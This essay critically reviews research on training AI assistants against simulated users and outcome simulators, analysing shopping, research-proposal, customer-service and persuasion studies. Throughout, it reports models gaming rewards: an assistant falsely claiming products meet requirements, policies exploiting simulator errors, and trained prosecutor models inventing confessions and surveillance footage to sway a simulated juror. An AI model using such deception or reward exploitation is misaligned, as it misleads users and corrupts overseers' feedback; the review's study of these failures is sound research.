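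### Two hundred real shoppers

To test whether people benefit too, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online for ten scenarios drawn at random from their test set. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on partial hindsight, both with DPO. Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, read the assistant's pre-generated replies, and chose a product or nothing. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

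People first rated the two assistants almost the same, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once they knew what they had bought, they rated the first 2.65 and the second 3.71. The average true outcome was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight, and the regret rates were 0.64 and 0.23. Immediate ratings correlated with true outcomes for the hindsight-trained assistant, but not significantly for the other.

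Liang and colleagues report very small p-values (about 4 in 100 million for the true outcome), but they calculated them as if each participant were a separate test. The 200 participants were reacting to only 20 sets of replies, all prepared in advance. The assistant trained on immediate feedback made false statements in 80% of the scenarios, and the hindsight-trained assistant made none. Even if we count scenarios instead of people, a split of eight in ten against none in ten would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. So the difference is real, at least for this kind of shop. However, the participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers had given them the requirement.

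When Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against real people, they also asked each person which of two shops they preferred. The simulated customer's choice matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, which came from the training set. Ten out of ten matches are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. Comparing against the majority also hides disagreement among people, since a 16–14 split counts as a full match. The check supports using the model as a stand-in for a typical shopper, but it doesn't test the simulator's predictions about products.

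### How much the simulator knew about the products

How to interpret these results depends on what the simulator had to predict, and the two versions of the paper describe this differently. In the first version, Liang and colleagues write that after the customer's decision "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome". In the later version, a world model simulates the outcome. The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same runs, because the first version's scores for partial hindsight exactly match those the later version reports for Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator.

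The paper's appendix prints the prompts for the customer and the evaluator but not for the simulator. The design and results nevertheless suggest that the simulator received the product table. The scenario generator picks each feature from a fixed menu, so general knowledge of televisions can't reveal whether set B in a particular scenario has 8K. Without the table, the simulator would give the same odds for every set, and training could not have taught the assistant which one to recommend. If the simulator had relied on the conversation instead, it would have repeated the assistant's false statements. Neither possibility fits the results, because true outcomes rose throughout hindsight training and the assistant became more truthful.

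The simulator must therefore have had at least the bought product's entry in the true table. This reading fits a discussion of one failure of partial hindsight, where Liang and colleagues mention that partial hindsight lacks observations for the other products. Oracle hindsight added the entries for those products.

When its prompt contains the correct product entry, a 70B model hardly has to predict anything, because it can read that the TV lacks 8K and describe a delivery without it. The main experiments therefore show that assistants become more honest when evaluators learn true facts about the purchase. This is useful to a shop, which has a table of its products, but there is no such table for the effects of a new drug on a particular patient. The main results are weak evidence that assistants would also become more honest if the simulator had to guess.

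### The customer's choice still depends on the conversation

Even a simulator that never receives the conversation can reward a false statement. The conversation affects what the customer buys, and the simulator's errors may differ from one product to another. Let $q(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the customer takes action $a$ after conversation $x$, and let $e(a)$ be the amount by which the simulator overrates the result of that action. The error in the simulated reward is then

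$$\sum_a q(a \mid x)\, e(a).$$

This sum depends on $x$ unless $e(a)$ is the same for every action. An assistant can't change how much the simulator overrates set B, but it can get more customers to buy set B.

The first television example shows how this could happen. The product table doesn't list a resolution for set B, so even a simulator given the whole table can't determine whether B has 8K. Suppose 90% of its rollouts for a purchase of B describe a set with 8K, whatever the assistant said. The evaluator gives 1 for 8K at B's low price, 0.7 for 8K at C's higher price and −1 for a set without 8K. Buying B then earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and buying C earns 0.7. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys C. If it claims that B has 8K, the customer buys B and the simulated reward is 0.1 higher, while the true outcome drops from 1 to −1. Training would reinforce the false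 claim even though the simulator never received it.

This kind of error could easily occur in the paper's settings. In three of Liang and colleagues' published examples, the assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the cheapest product had a feature that the table left unspecified. A simulator that was too optimistic about unspecified features would reward such claims in every product category.

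Isolating the simulator still makes the incentive much smaller, though it doesn't remove it. The error can't change between two conversations by more than the gap between the most overrated and the most underrated action. A shop with three products offers only four actions, so the policy has few errors to exploit, and someone could check all four predictions by hand. A simulator that reads the conversation can make a different mistake for every possible wording, and nobody can check them all.

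The definitions allow for this channel, since the customer's state of mind $z$ is supposed to affect behavior. The argument from independence covers errors about what follows a given action, but not the choice of action. It also covers only one of the three ways wording can raise a score. The other two remain because the simulated customer has to read the conversation to respond to it, and the evaluator in RLHS judges the outcome together with the earlier conversation. A pleasant manner could therefore still raise the rating even if every prediction about the product were correct.

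### The dishwasher the assistant left out

Liang and colleagues report a failure of their own method that can occur without any simulator error. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, and the listing for C ($584) had no information about its racks. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained on partial hindsight recommended A as the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought A, explaining that there was no information about B and C.

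Liang and colleagues describe the hindsight-trained assistant as withholding information, but its statement about A was also false, because B had adjustable racks too and cost $180 less. On the paper's scale, the customer's true outcome is 770/950, or about 0.81. This is far better than the −1 for buying C, but the false statement still caused a loss.

Partial hindsight cannot catch this, because even if the simulator describes the delivery of A perfectly, adjustable racks included, an evaluator who sees only that delivery has no reason to complain. The paper acknowledges that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices or deceive customers about them. Human raters often have an incomplete view too. A real customer who bought A could go years without learning about B, so replacing the simulator with reality wouldn't necessarily help.

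Oracle hindsight addresses this by also showing the evaluator the alternatives. This is easy with three dishwashers and a complete table. For most advice, the alternatives are events that never happened, so someone has to simulate each one. Each extra simulation can be wrong, and the comparison between simulations now affects the rating.

### When the output is the plan

Everything so far assumes that the assistant gives advice and a person acts on it. In Liang and colleagues' formal model, the next state of the world depends on the current state and the person's action, and the AI's words have no direct effect. The simulator can therefore simulate the outcome of the person's action even if its prompt leaves out the AI's words.

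A simulator for an agent works differently. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), a paper on agents that can consult a simulator before they act, the prediction is

$$S_{\text{pred}} = W(S_t, a_t),$$

where $W$ is the simulator, $S_t$ the current state and $a_t$ the agent's own action. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise describes simulators that receive the current observation, the task and the robot's candidate actions. Without $a_t$, the simulator would predict the same result whatever the agent did. Every output would have the same average score, and training would have nothing to learn from except noise.

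A simulator's error on a treatment plan can also depend on what the plan contains, because the simulator has to read the dose to tell 5 milligrams from 50. If it underestimates the side effects of high doses, training favors high doses. A plan may include sentences such as "patients tolerate this well", which could change the prediction without affecting the patient.

One could copy the drug, dose and schedule into a form and show the simulator only the form. This removes the reassuring sentence and restores part of the independence argument, but the error about high doses remains. Copying can also introduce errors, as the misread plans in SocioHack show. Less can be removed from a program, because a developer can delete the comments but must keep the code that determines what happens. The overrated optimizer change in Lin and colleagues' experiment was an error of this kind, since the simulator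 had to read the proposal to score it.

Liang and colleagues suggest using hindsight for code, such as a program a user requests to fit a curve to some data. One program fits the data perfectly but does badly on new data, and an evaluator who judges immediately may prefer it. Testing the programs on new data first would give better feedback. If someone runs the test, no simulator is needed. If a language model predicts the result instead, it has to read the program, so its prediction is no longer independent of the program. Hindsight is well justified either way, but the claim that simulator errors do no harm doesn't apply in either case.

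### Small and inaccurate simulators still helped

Liang and colleagues' best reply is their experiment with a weak simulator. They replaced the 70B model with the assistant's own 7B model, which simulated outcomes less accurately. The true outcome after PPO was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback, so the small simulator kept about 93% of the improvement. If the assistant could routinely exploit simulator errors, one would expect a much bigger loss. They also expect the method to improve as simulators do, so the small model may be close to the worst case.

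This is evidence that hindsight doesn't need a near-perfect simulator. It also fits the reasoning about actions. With only four possible actions, many of the small model's mistakes probably followed no pattern that the assistant could learn, and such mistakes only weaken the training signal. The average rating was 0.08 higher with the small simulator and the true outcome 0.06 lower, so the gap between them grew from 0.23 to 0.37, as we would expect with a worse simulator. The differences are larger than the reported spreads of 0.03 to 0.04, but not by much, and one pair of runs isn't enough to confirm the effect.

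The training procedure also limits how far the result generalizes. Liang and colleagues collected the simulated customer's comparisons before training the assistant. With DPO, the assistant learned from this fixed set. With PPO, a reward model trained on the set scored the assistant's new answers. In both cases, the simulator never predicted the consequences of what the assistant wrote later in training. If the assistant had drifted toward products that the small simulator overrated, no new simulations would have rewarded the drift, although the reward model could have learned some of the same errors from the original comparisons.

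Research proposals and software tasks, by contrast, often need a simulator that scores each new batch of outputs during training. The policy can then keep trying variations, and any variation the simulator overrates gets a high score. The 0.12 is good evidence that a weak simulator can label a fixed set of shopping conversations usefully when it has the product facts, but it doesn't show how reliable the same simulator would be over thousands of updates if it had to predict those facts.

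## Checks against real results, other simulators and real people

Lin and colleagues tested a simulator that had to score every new batch of outputs. At several points in training, they carried out a sample of the policy's research proposals to check how accurate the predicted gains were.

### Research proposals checked by experiment

The LM2LM method uses three language models. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to the training recipe of a small language model. The simulator, GPT-6-sol, predicts how much each change would help. GPT-6-astra writes the code for any proposal the researchers decide to run. The small models belong to eight families. Four of these write text from left to right, and the other four are "diffusion" models, which fill in hidden words in a flexible order. Each task combines a model family, a model size and a training budget. The researchers used 40 tasks for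 training and kept 10 for testing.

The simulator never receives the policy's prose. Its prompt contains the reference recipe, the settings the proposal would change (with old and new values) and records of real experiments. The policy therefore can't influence the simulator with reassuring wording, and can exploit only errors about the changes themselves.

Training began with 100 real records in the simulator's prompt and ran for 96 steps, during which the simulator scored about 24,600 proposals. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers paused training, ran some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and added the measured results to the prompt. This method, called *on-policy calibration*, corrects the simulator with real outcomes of the current policy's own proposals. The three rounds took another 100 runs in total.

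The 200 real runs and all the simulator's predictions together cost about $40,000, of which the predictions were less than $1,000. Training the policy cost another $16,000. Lin and colleagues estimate that running every proposal would cost $16 million, but they assume 45 processor-hours per run, and their 200 runs averaged about 14. At that rate, running all 24,600 proposals would have cost nearly $5 million, about 120 times the $40,000 spent on the real runs and predictions.

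In the final test, each competing model wrote four proposals for each of 60 research situations from the held-out left-to-right tasks, and the researchers ran them all. They measured the change in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and counted a reduction as a gain. In thousandths of a bit, the untrained policy's proposals averaged −7.9 and the trained policy's averaged +17.1, an improvement of about 1.3% on the reference recipes. The share of harmful proposals fell from 70% to 39% on these tasks and from 60% to 8% on the diffusion tasks. The trained policy also proposed better changes than GPT-6-sol, the model that had scored it, which averaged +6.5 on the left-to-right tasks.

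Much of the 17.1 average comes from one model family, Qwen3, which accounts for 12 of the 60 situations. Without Qwen3 the average is 4.4, still above the next-best method's 3.1. Training on predicted consequences can produce real improvements even when the predictions are imperfect.

### A simulator that ranks worse than chance

Lin and colleagues also trained a policy whose simulator kept its original 100 records throughout, and they extended both runs to 128 steps. At each checkpoint they ran the policy's proposals for the held-out situations and compared the results with the predictions. The fixed simulator ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, below the 50% expected by chance.

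Accuracy fell below 50%, so the simulator ranked the worse proposal higher more often than not. If the policy's proposals had only become too similar to tell apart, accuracy would have settled near 50%. The cosine similarity between predicted and real advantages (how far each proposal lies above or below its group's average) fell from 0.69 to −0.42. When predicted and real advantages tend to move in opposite directions like this, further training on the predictions should lower the true outcome.

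The table shows how often the predicted and real results for a proposal fell on the same side of the group's average. If they fall on opposite sides, training pushes the proposal's probability in the wrong direction.

| Training step | Fixed records | Calibrated records |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

At step 16 both simulators still had the same 100 records, so the difference of 0.10 in the first row suggests how much two runs can differ by chance. By step 128 the difference was 0.19 in the other direction. At step 96, overestimation reached about 2.0 for the fixed simulator and 0.85 for the calibrated one, on the training scale of −6 to 6. A fourth calibration reduced the calibrated simulator's overestimation to 0.17 by step 128.

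By then the two policies were writing different proposals, which made them harder to compare. The researchers therefore rescored the calibrated policy's proposals with the original 100 records. Accuracy on pairs at steps 64, 96 and 128 was 0.49, 0.46 and 0.44 with the original records, and 0.64, 0.61 and 0.61 with the latest records. The proposals were identical, so the extra records account for the difference.

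After step 16, the calibrated policy no longer trained on the original simulator's scores, yet that simulator still fell slightly below chance on the policy's proposals. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from proposals unlike anything in the records. Training directly against the fixed simulator may explain the further drop from 0.44 to 0.37.

The damage was worst on NanoChat, where the overrated optimizer change had spread to 79% of training proposals. The untrained policy's proposals had an average real gain of −11.3. After 96 steps with the fixed simulator, the average was −10.8, so training had achieved almost nothing while the simulator kept rewarding the change. With calibration the average was still a loss, at −1.9, but the calibrated policy did better in all 17 NanoChat situations. Only GPT-6-sol with 300 real records in its prompt had a positive average, at 0.7, so there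 may have been little left to gain on this family.

### Which real results to collect

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of using the 100 extra runs. Running the current policy's top-rated proposals gave the 17.1 reported above. Adding 100 random records from an existing collection before training, then leaving the simulator unchanged, gave 14.8. Running a random sample of the current policy's proposals gave only 10.8.

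So up-to-date results don't automatically help. The random sample contained no example of the overrated NanoChat change in the first round, so the simulator kept rewarding the change until the second round, after step 40. The policy was slow to follow the corrected scores, and the change's share of NanoChat proposals peaked at 80% at step 48. Top-rated selection ran seven proposals with that change in the first round. Five of them made the model worse, and the change's share peaked at 45%. This fits the best-of-100 example, since the highest-scoring outputs also tend to be the most overrated.

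Random selection also caused harm by adding an accurate but misleading result. One sampled proposal replaced part of the attention mechanism (the component that relates words to each other) in a model from the OLMo family, and it happened to improve performance on its training task by 1.43%. The simulator began to reward this change once the result was in its prompt. At step 96, 53% of the policy's proposals for held-out OLMo tasks made this change, and its average real gain on those tasks was −16.4. A real measurement can create a new error for the policy to exploit if the simulator generalizes from it too readily.

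Selecting the top-rated changes leaves some of the simulator's errors uncorrected, because changes it wrongly rates low are rarely run. Meanwhile, training makes those changes less common.

The advantage of calibration over 200 fixed records is modest at step 96. The policy trained with the fixed records achieved about 91% of the calibrated policy's improvement over the untrained policy, although the calibrated policy had the better average in 70% of situations. The difference might well grow with longer training, since the simulator with 100 fixed records overestimated sharply more after step 64. But the paper's error bars come from resampling research situations and don't capture variation between training runs, so the difference between 17.1 and 14.8 could be partly luck.

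WMRL, a concurrent method, also uses real runs. As Lin and colleagues describe it, WMRL rescales the simulator's predictions at every training step with a monotone mapping fitted to real results. An increasing mapping can reduce overestimation but can't change which of two proposals the simulator ranks higher, so it would not have fixed the 37%.

### A different model as the user

Unlike the effect of a new training recipe, which a computer can measure, the effect of a conversation has to be measured with people. Researchers can run a simpler check without recruiting anyone by using a different language model to simulate the user after training. *LOGIGEN* did this with agents that handle customer requests by changing records in a database.

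In these tasks, the reward does not depend on the simulated user's opinion. The simulated user has a description of its request and reveals it over the conversation. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, row by row, and the agent succeeds only if they match. During training, the agent also gets credit for progress and a penalty for breaking the business rules.

In the experiment, two agents started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user, at temperature 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. Both were tested on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. With GPT-4.1 as the user, the retail score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, its score stayed high to the end. The agent trained at 1.0 earned lower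 rewards in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

The database check makes a false success unlikely, so the exploit has to rely on the help the simulated user gives. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2. For example, an agent might find a question that makes this user list every detail of an order at once, and so never learn to look the details up. It would then fail with a user who answered more briefly. The scores also fit a milder explanation, in which the agent got used to one model's way of writing and became worse at understanding others. Under either explanation, the training reward kept rising while the agent became less useful to users other than DeepSeek-V3.2.

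The same caution applies to the paper's main result. Its best agent completed 79.5% of the benchmark's tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the same model it had trained with, whereas GPT-5 scored 80.0% with GPT-4.1 as the user. The best agent's score may hold up, because it trained at temperature 1.0, where the experiment showed no decline, but a test with an unfamiliar user would have been more convincing.

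If a policy's score drops when a second simulator replaces the first, part of the score depended on the first simulator. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting simulator errors, because two language models can make the same mistake. Suppose a phrase adds 0.3 to the simulated reward and nothing to the true outcome, and that 0.2 of this comes from an error both models share and 0.1 from an error only the training simulator makes. Switching simulators then lowers the score by 0.1, and the other 0.2 goes undetected. Shared errors are likely in simulated users, since developers train most assistant models to be cooperative. An agent that relies on users answering every question patiently and in full could pass with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 and still fail with real people.

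A drop also doesn't show which of the two simulators is closer to real users. GPT-4.1 could be the less realistic one. That seems less likely here, because the agent trained with the more varied user did well with both models, but only a test with people could confirm it.

### Asking the policy to predict its simulator

In SocioHack, Liu and colleagues tested whether the policy model could predict which of two plans its simulator would rank higher, a check that needs neither real results nor a second simulator. On 441 pairs of plans, the policy model did little better than chance.

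The model picked the first plan shown 66% of the time when that plan was the successful one and 58.5% of the time when it wasn't, a difference of only 7.5 percentage points.

Failing this test doesn't rule out exploitation, because training can make an overrated phrase more common even if the policy can't predict which plans will score higher. The test is also least sensitive to the most widespread exploits, because the researchers took both plans in each pair from the same point in training. If nearly every plan at that point contains an exploit, both plans in a pair will contain it, and it can't help anyone guess which one scored higher.

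Passing wouldn't have shown exploitation either, because a model that understood the regulations well could predict an accurate simulator's scores just by working out which plan would succeed. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against the view that the policy understood the loopholes, and almost no evidence about the simulator's accuracy.

The human checks in the same study are more informative, but they cover only the simulator's first step, listing a plan's actions. Both annotators accepted the list for 52 of the 64 plans, and both rejected it for one. They never saw the predicted state of the institution or the score, so they could not have caught a mistake in either. Each environment has written rules for what every action does, so people could also check these later steps by hand.

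Liu and colleagues also had people check the language model that matched the policy's strategies to loopholes regulators later closed. People agreed with the model on 93 of 100 pairs of strategies and historical amendments, including 47 of the 50 pairs it had called matches. If those error rates hold generally, the share of strategies that match a real loophole would be about 86%, rather than the reported 91%. That is still good evidence that most of the strategies exploited the rules. It doesn't validate the size of the scores, such as the 25-fold improvement in the social-media environment, because a strategy can use a real loophole while the simulator greatly overstates what it would earn.

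### Assistants trained with different simulated users

The most direct check is to let people use the trained assistants. Liang and colleagues did this with 200 shoppers, comparing assistants that differed in when the simulated customer gave its rating during training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the simulated user.

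The researchers based their main simulators on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. They prompted one version to play a human user, and first trained another to imitate the messages of real users in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. Each simulator then talked with a smaller assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, for up to five exchanges. Two other language models, given the user's goal, scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers used these scores to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The scoring models, scoring rule and starting assistant were the same every time, so the simulated user could affect the result only through its messages.

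The researchers then asked 283 people to talk with the assistants and say which of two they preferred. The assistant trained with the role-playing user had earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitation of real users to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time (both ±3.8 points).

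With the role-playing user, simulated reward rose but human preference hardly changed. This looks like simulator exploitation, but the cause may be different. Suh and colleagues point out that role-playing models write orderly, cooperative messages, so an assistant that trains with them practices conversations that real people seldom have. Such practice can be useless even if the assistant has found nothing that the simulator overrates. The small change in human preference fits this explanation quite well, since strong exploitation would more likely have made the assistant worse.

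An automated test ranked the assistants in the same order as the human test, but both trained assistants' advantages over the untrained one looked bigger. The test used WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the assistant's next reply. With three new language models as judges, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, and the assistant trained with the imitation of real users beat it 68.4% of the time. The margins of error leave room for a small real benefit from training with the role-playing user.

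On WildBench, the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one rose when the role-playing user was made more realistic. Starting each conversation with a real person's first message raised it to 59.9%, and adding varied personalities raised it to 61.3%. Using a bigger and newer model, Qwen3-32B, to play the user gave 63.3%. Training the simulator on real users' messages made more difference than the size of the model. A simulator trained this way gave 67.9% with 7 billion parameters and 75.0% with 32 billion.

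Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators that weren't used to train it. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with a simulator trained on what real users write, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing models. Replacing one role-playing model with another, as *LOGIGEN* does, is therefore a fairly weak test, and a simulator trained on real users' writing would probably expose more problems.

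### Persuasion results that depend on the partner

Three studies of persuasion show how badly a simulated person can rank competing methods, which is the kind of error that training could exploit. The studies can't show exploitation itself, because none of them trains a policy against the simulated person. Only one trains anything, and it learns from recorded conversations.

In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries to persuade residents to leave their homes before a wildfire. At each turn it chooses one of several persuasive styles, using a rule trained with reinforcement learning on past conversations. They compared it with a plain language model and with one that looks up relevant passages from those conversations. When GPT-4o-mini played the residents, DiPS came last, persuading 63% of them, against 81% for the plain model and 78% for the model with lookup.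 When people played the residents, DiPS came first with 79%, ahead of the other two, at 74% and 68%.

These percentages are averages over the characters, and the raw counts are small. With people, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the plain model in 42. With simulated residents, DiPS succeeded in 17 of 27 and the plain model in 22. A reversal of this size could easily be due to chance.

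Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the simulated residents to give each one a specific obstacle. Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, now refused to leave without a definite transport plan. They also improved the agent's prompts. In the new simulation, DiPS led with 92%, followed by the plain model with 88% and the model with lookup with 78%, the same order as with people. But the researchers already knew the human results when they made these changes, and they didn't test the new agent on people. The match shows that researchers can adjust a simulator to reproduce a known ranking, but it does not show whether the adjusted simulator would predict a new one.

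In the human conversations, the agents persuaded 77–84% of participants who behaved as the scenario led one to expect, but 47–60% of those who made new demands or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. This suggests that the first simulator may have missed such unexpected behavior. An agent trained only with residents who follow their script would get no practice at handling it.

Simulators disagree more sharply in Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, which evaluates persuaders without training any. The researchers compared five leading language models with a deliberately naive persuader that repeats "This proposition is true" (or "false"), followed by the proposition, every turn. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each of three simulated targets. The first target was an ordinary language model. The second was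 a language model whose prompt described how beliefs about the topic depend on each other. The third stored those beliefs as explicit probabilities, split each message into separate claims and updated the probabilities by a fixed rule before writing a reply.

The naive persuader came second out of six with the ordinary model, first with the model that had the description, and last with the target that stored probabilities. In one conversation about internet censorship, the ordinary model's belief moved from 0.03 to 0.92 after the repeated sentence but stayed at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments. A policy trained on the ordinary model's reactions could learn not to use arguments.

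A language model that judged how human each conversation looked gave the target with explicit probabilities 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary model 65, which is some evidence that this target is the more accurate one. But when Moore and colleagues compared the targets' final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar beliefs, the average errors were nearly identical, at 0.143 for the target with explicit probabilities and 0.145 for each of the other two. (People differed from each other by 0.151.) That comparison covered a single proposition, and the people in the study had faced a capable persuader, GPT-5. Simulators that predict people about equally well in such conversations can therefore give completely different results for a message nobody has tried on people, and training is good at finding unusual messages.

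A simulated person can also be too hard to persuade. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set up a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts about them. In one version, the target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts made a proposal better by its values. When persuaders had to find out the program's information and preferences, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. With people as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the target knew and wanted. The researchers suggest that o3 persuaded people through rhetoric, which had no effect on the program. This study, too, only evaluates existing persuaders.

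A policy trained with that program would get no credit for rhetoric, however well it works on people, so its simulated reward would understate its influence. That might be an advantage in this game. Moore and colleagues designed the game so that a target with all the facts would reject the persuader's proposal, so the persuader can win only if the target makes a choice it wouldn't make with full information. A more lifelike simulated target would predict those wins more accurately, and training on them would produce a policy better at misleading people.

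## Audits of what trained models say to simulated people

Other researchers have trained models to persuade or please a simulated person and then counted the tactics the models used. The tactics fall into three groups: persuasive framing, which changes emphasis and tone but not facts; false or reassuring claims; and wording that works because of habits peculiar to language models. The counts show which tactics the reward reinforced, but not whether the simulator was wrong about people or correctly predicted that they would be misled. Researchers have to examine that question separately for each group of tactics.

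### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The policy plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. A second language model plays the juror. The prosecutor argues for three rounds, and after each round the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The simulated reward is the juror's final probability minus its starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the list is fixed, an auditor can check every factual claim against it, which is rarely possible in an open debate.

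The prosecutors were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. Training ran for 100 steps on 1,121 trials, with another 100 trials held out for testing. A neutral juror started at a probability of 0.5, while a "stubborn" juror, instructed to demand overwhelming proof, started at 0.1.

Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The largest possible shift is 0.9, so the trained prosecutors left this juror about 96% sure of guilt. Over the same 100 training steps, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game the 4B model played against the stubborn juror contained an invented claim, compared with 73% against the neutral juror. After training, the models also invented claims in two tasks outside the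 training set, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to change diet.

In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable had found under a bed. The juror's estimate after the first round was 0.45. The trained 4B prosecutor then cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the pub. Neither was in the evidence, and all the Old Bailey trials in this collection predate surveillance video.

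The Qwen model that played the juror also counted the prosecutors' tactics. It looked for 42 tactics, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Some of the 11 distort the facts, for instance by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others are coercive, such as making threats or dictating what the juror should believe. People reviewed the model's judgments on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. But those games came from untrained prosecutors and from prosecutors trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics, not from the prosecutors with six inventions per game. The true count for that last group could be somewhat different, though counting errors probably can't explain an increase this large.

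### Which tactics earned the reward

To find out what the juror responded to, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games in which the prosecutor's instructions varied. Some prompts left the choice of tactics open, some prescribed a single tactic, and some listed all 42 and forbade the misaligned ones. Strong evidence makes a case easier to win whatever the prosecutor does, and some prompts produce better arguments than others. The researchers therefore removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of prompt and model, before correlating each tactic with the juror's final belief.

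Misrepresentation, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the highest correlations with how far the juror shifted. They were also the misaligned tactics that training increased most. Logical argument and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point) also correlated with larger shifts, so the reward favors whatever moves the juror, whether or not it is honest.

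These correlations don't prove that a tactic caused the shift, since an argument with an invented confession may also be more forceful in other ways. They also understate rare tactics. If a tactic appears in a share $p$ of games and the juror's belief is higher by $\Delta$ in those games, the correlation is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the belief. A tactic that adds 0.3 but appears in 1% of games gets a lower correlation than one that adds 0.1 and appears in half of them. Reinforcement also depends on how common a behavior already is, so the correlations are a reasonable guide to what training picks up early and a poor guide to what it may find later.

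### False and reassuring claims

Under the juror's prompt, the prosecutor may withhold evidence, but any evidence revealed "is always true". The juror never receives the list, and there is no defense lawyer to object, so believing an invented confession is the right response to the instructions. A real person given the same assurance might well believe it too. If so, the juror is accurate and the fault lies in rewarding belief. The setup is still a bad simulation of an actual courtroom, where someone would ask to see the surveillance video. Wei and colleagues had no human jurors, so their study doesn't show how much of the reward would remain with people. The video is the best hint of a plain simulator error, because anyone who noticed the date of the case would have dismissed it, while a juror that ends up 96% sure on average can't have rejected many inventions.

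In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found smaller increases with much milder training. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source text. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including some from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages at a time and chose one.

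*Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the message that most of the audience chose and trains the model to imitate it. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages. Both methods resemble reinforcement learning because they select examples by reward, but both are supervised training on a fixed set of examples. The policy never writes new messages for the audience to score during training. El and Zou left to future work methods in which it does, such as the one Wei and colleagues used.

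The table gives each trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%, and the share of its messages that GPT-4o flagged as deceptive. A sales message counts as deceptive if it uses a deceptive selling practice, and a message in the other two tasks counts if it includes a number that isn't in the source.

| Task and model | Gain, rejection fine-tuning | Gain, text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged, rejection fine-tuning | Flagged, text feedback |
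|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but usually only slightly. With text feedback, Llama's flagged sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. Qwen's flagged social media posts rose much more, from about 17 to 49. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7% in relative terms, while text feedback raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%.

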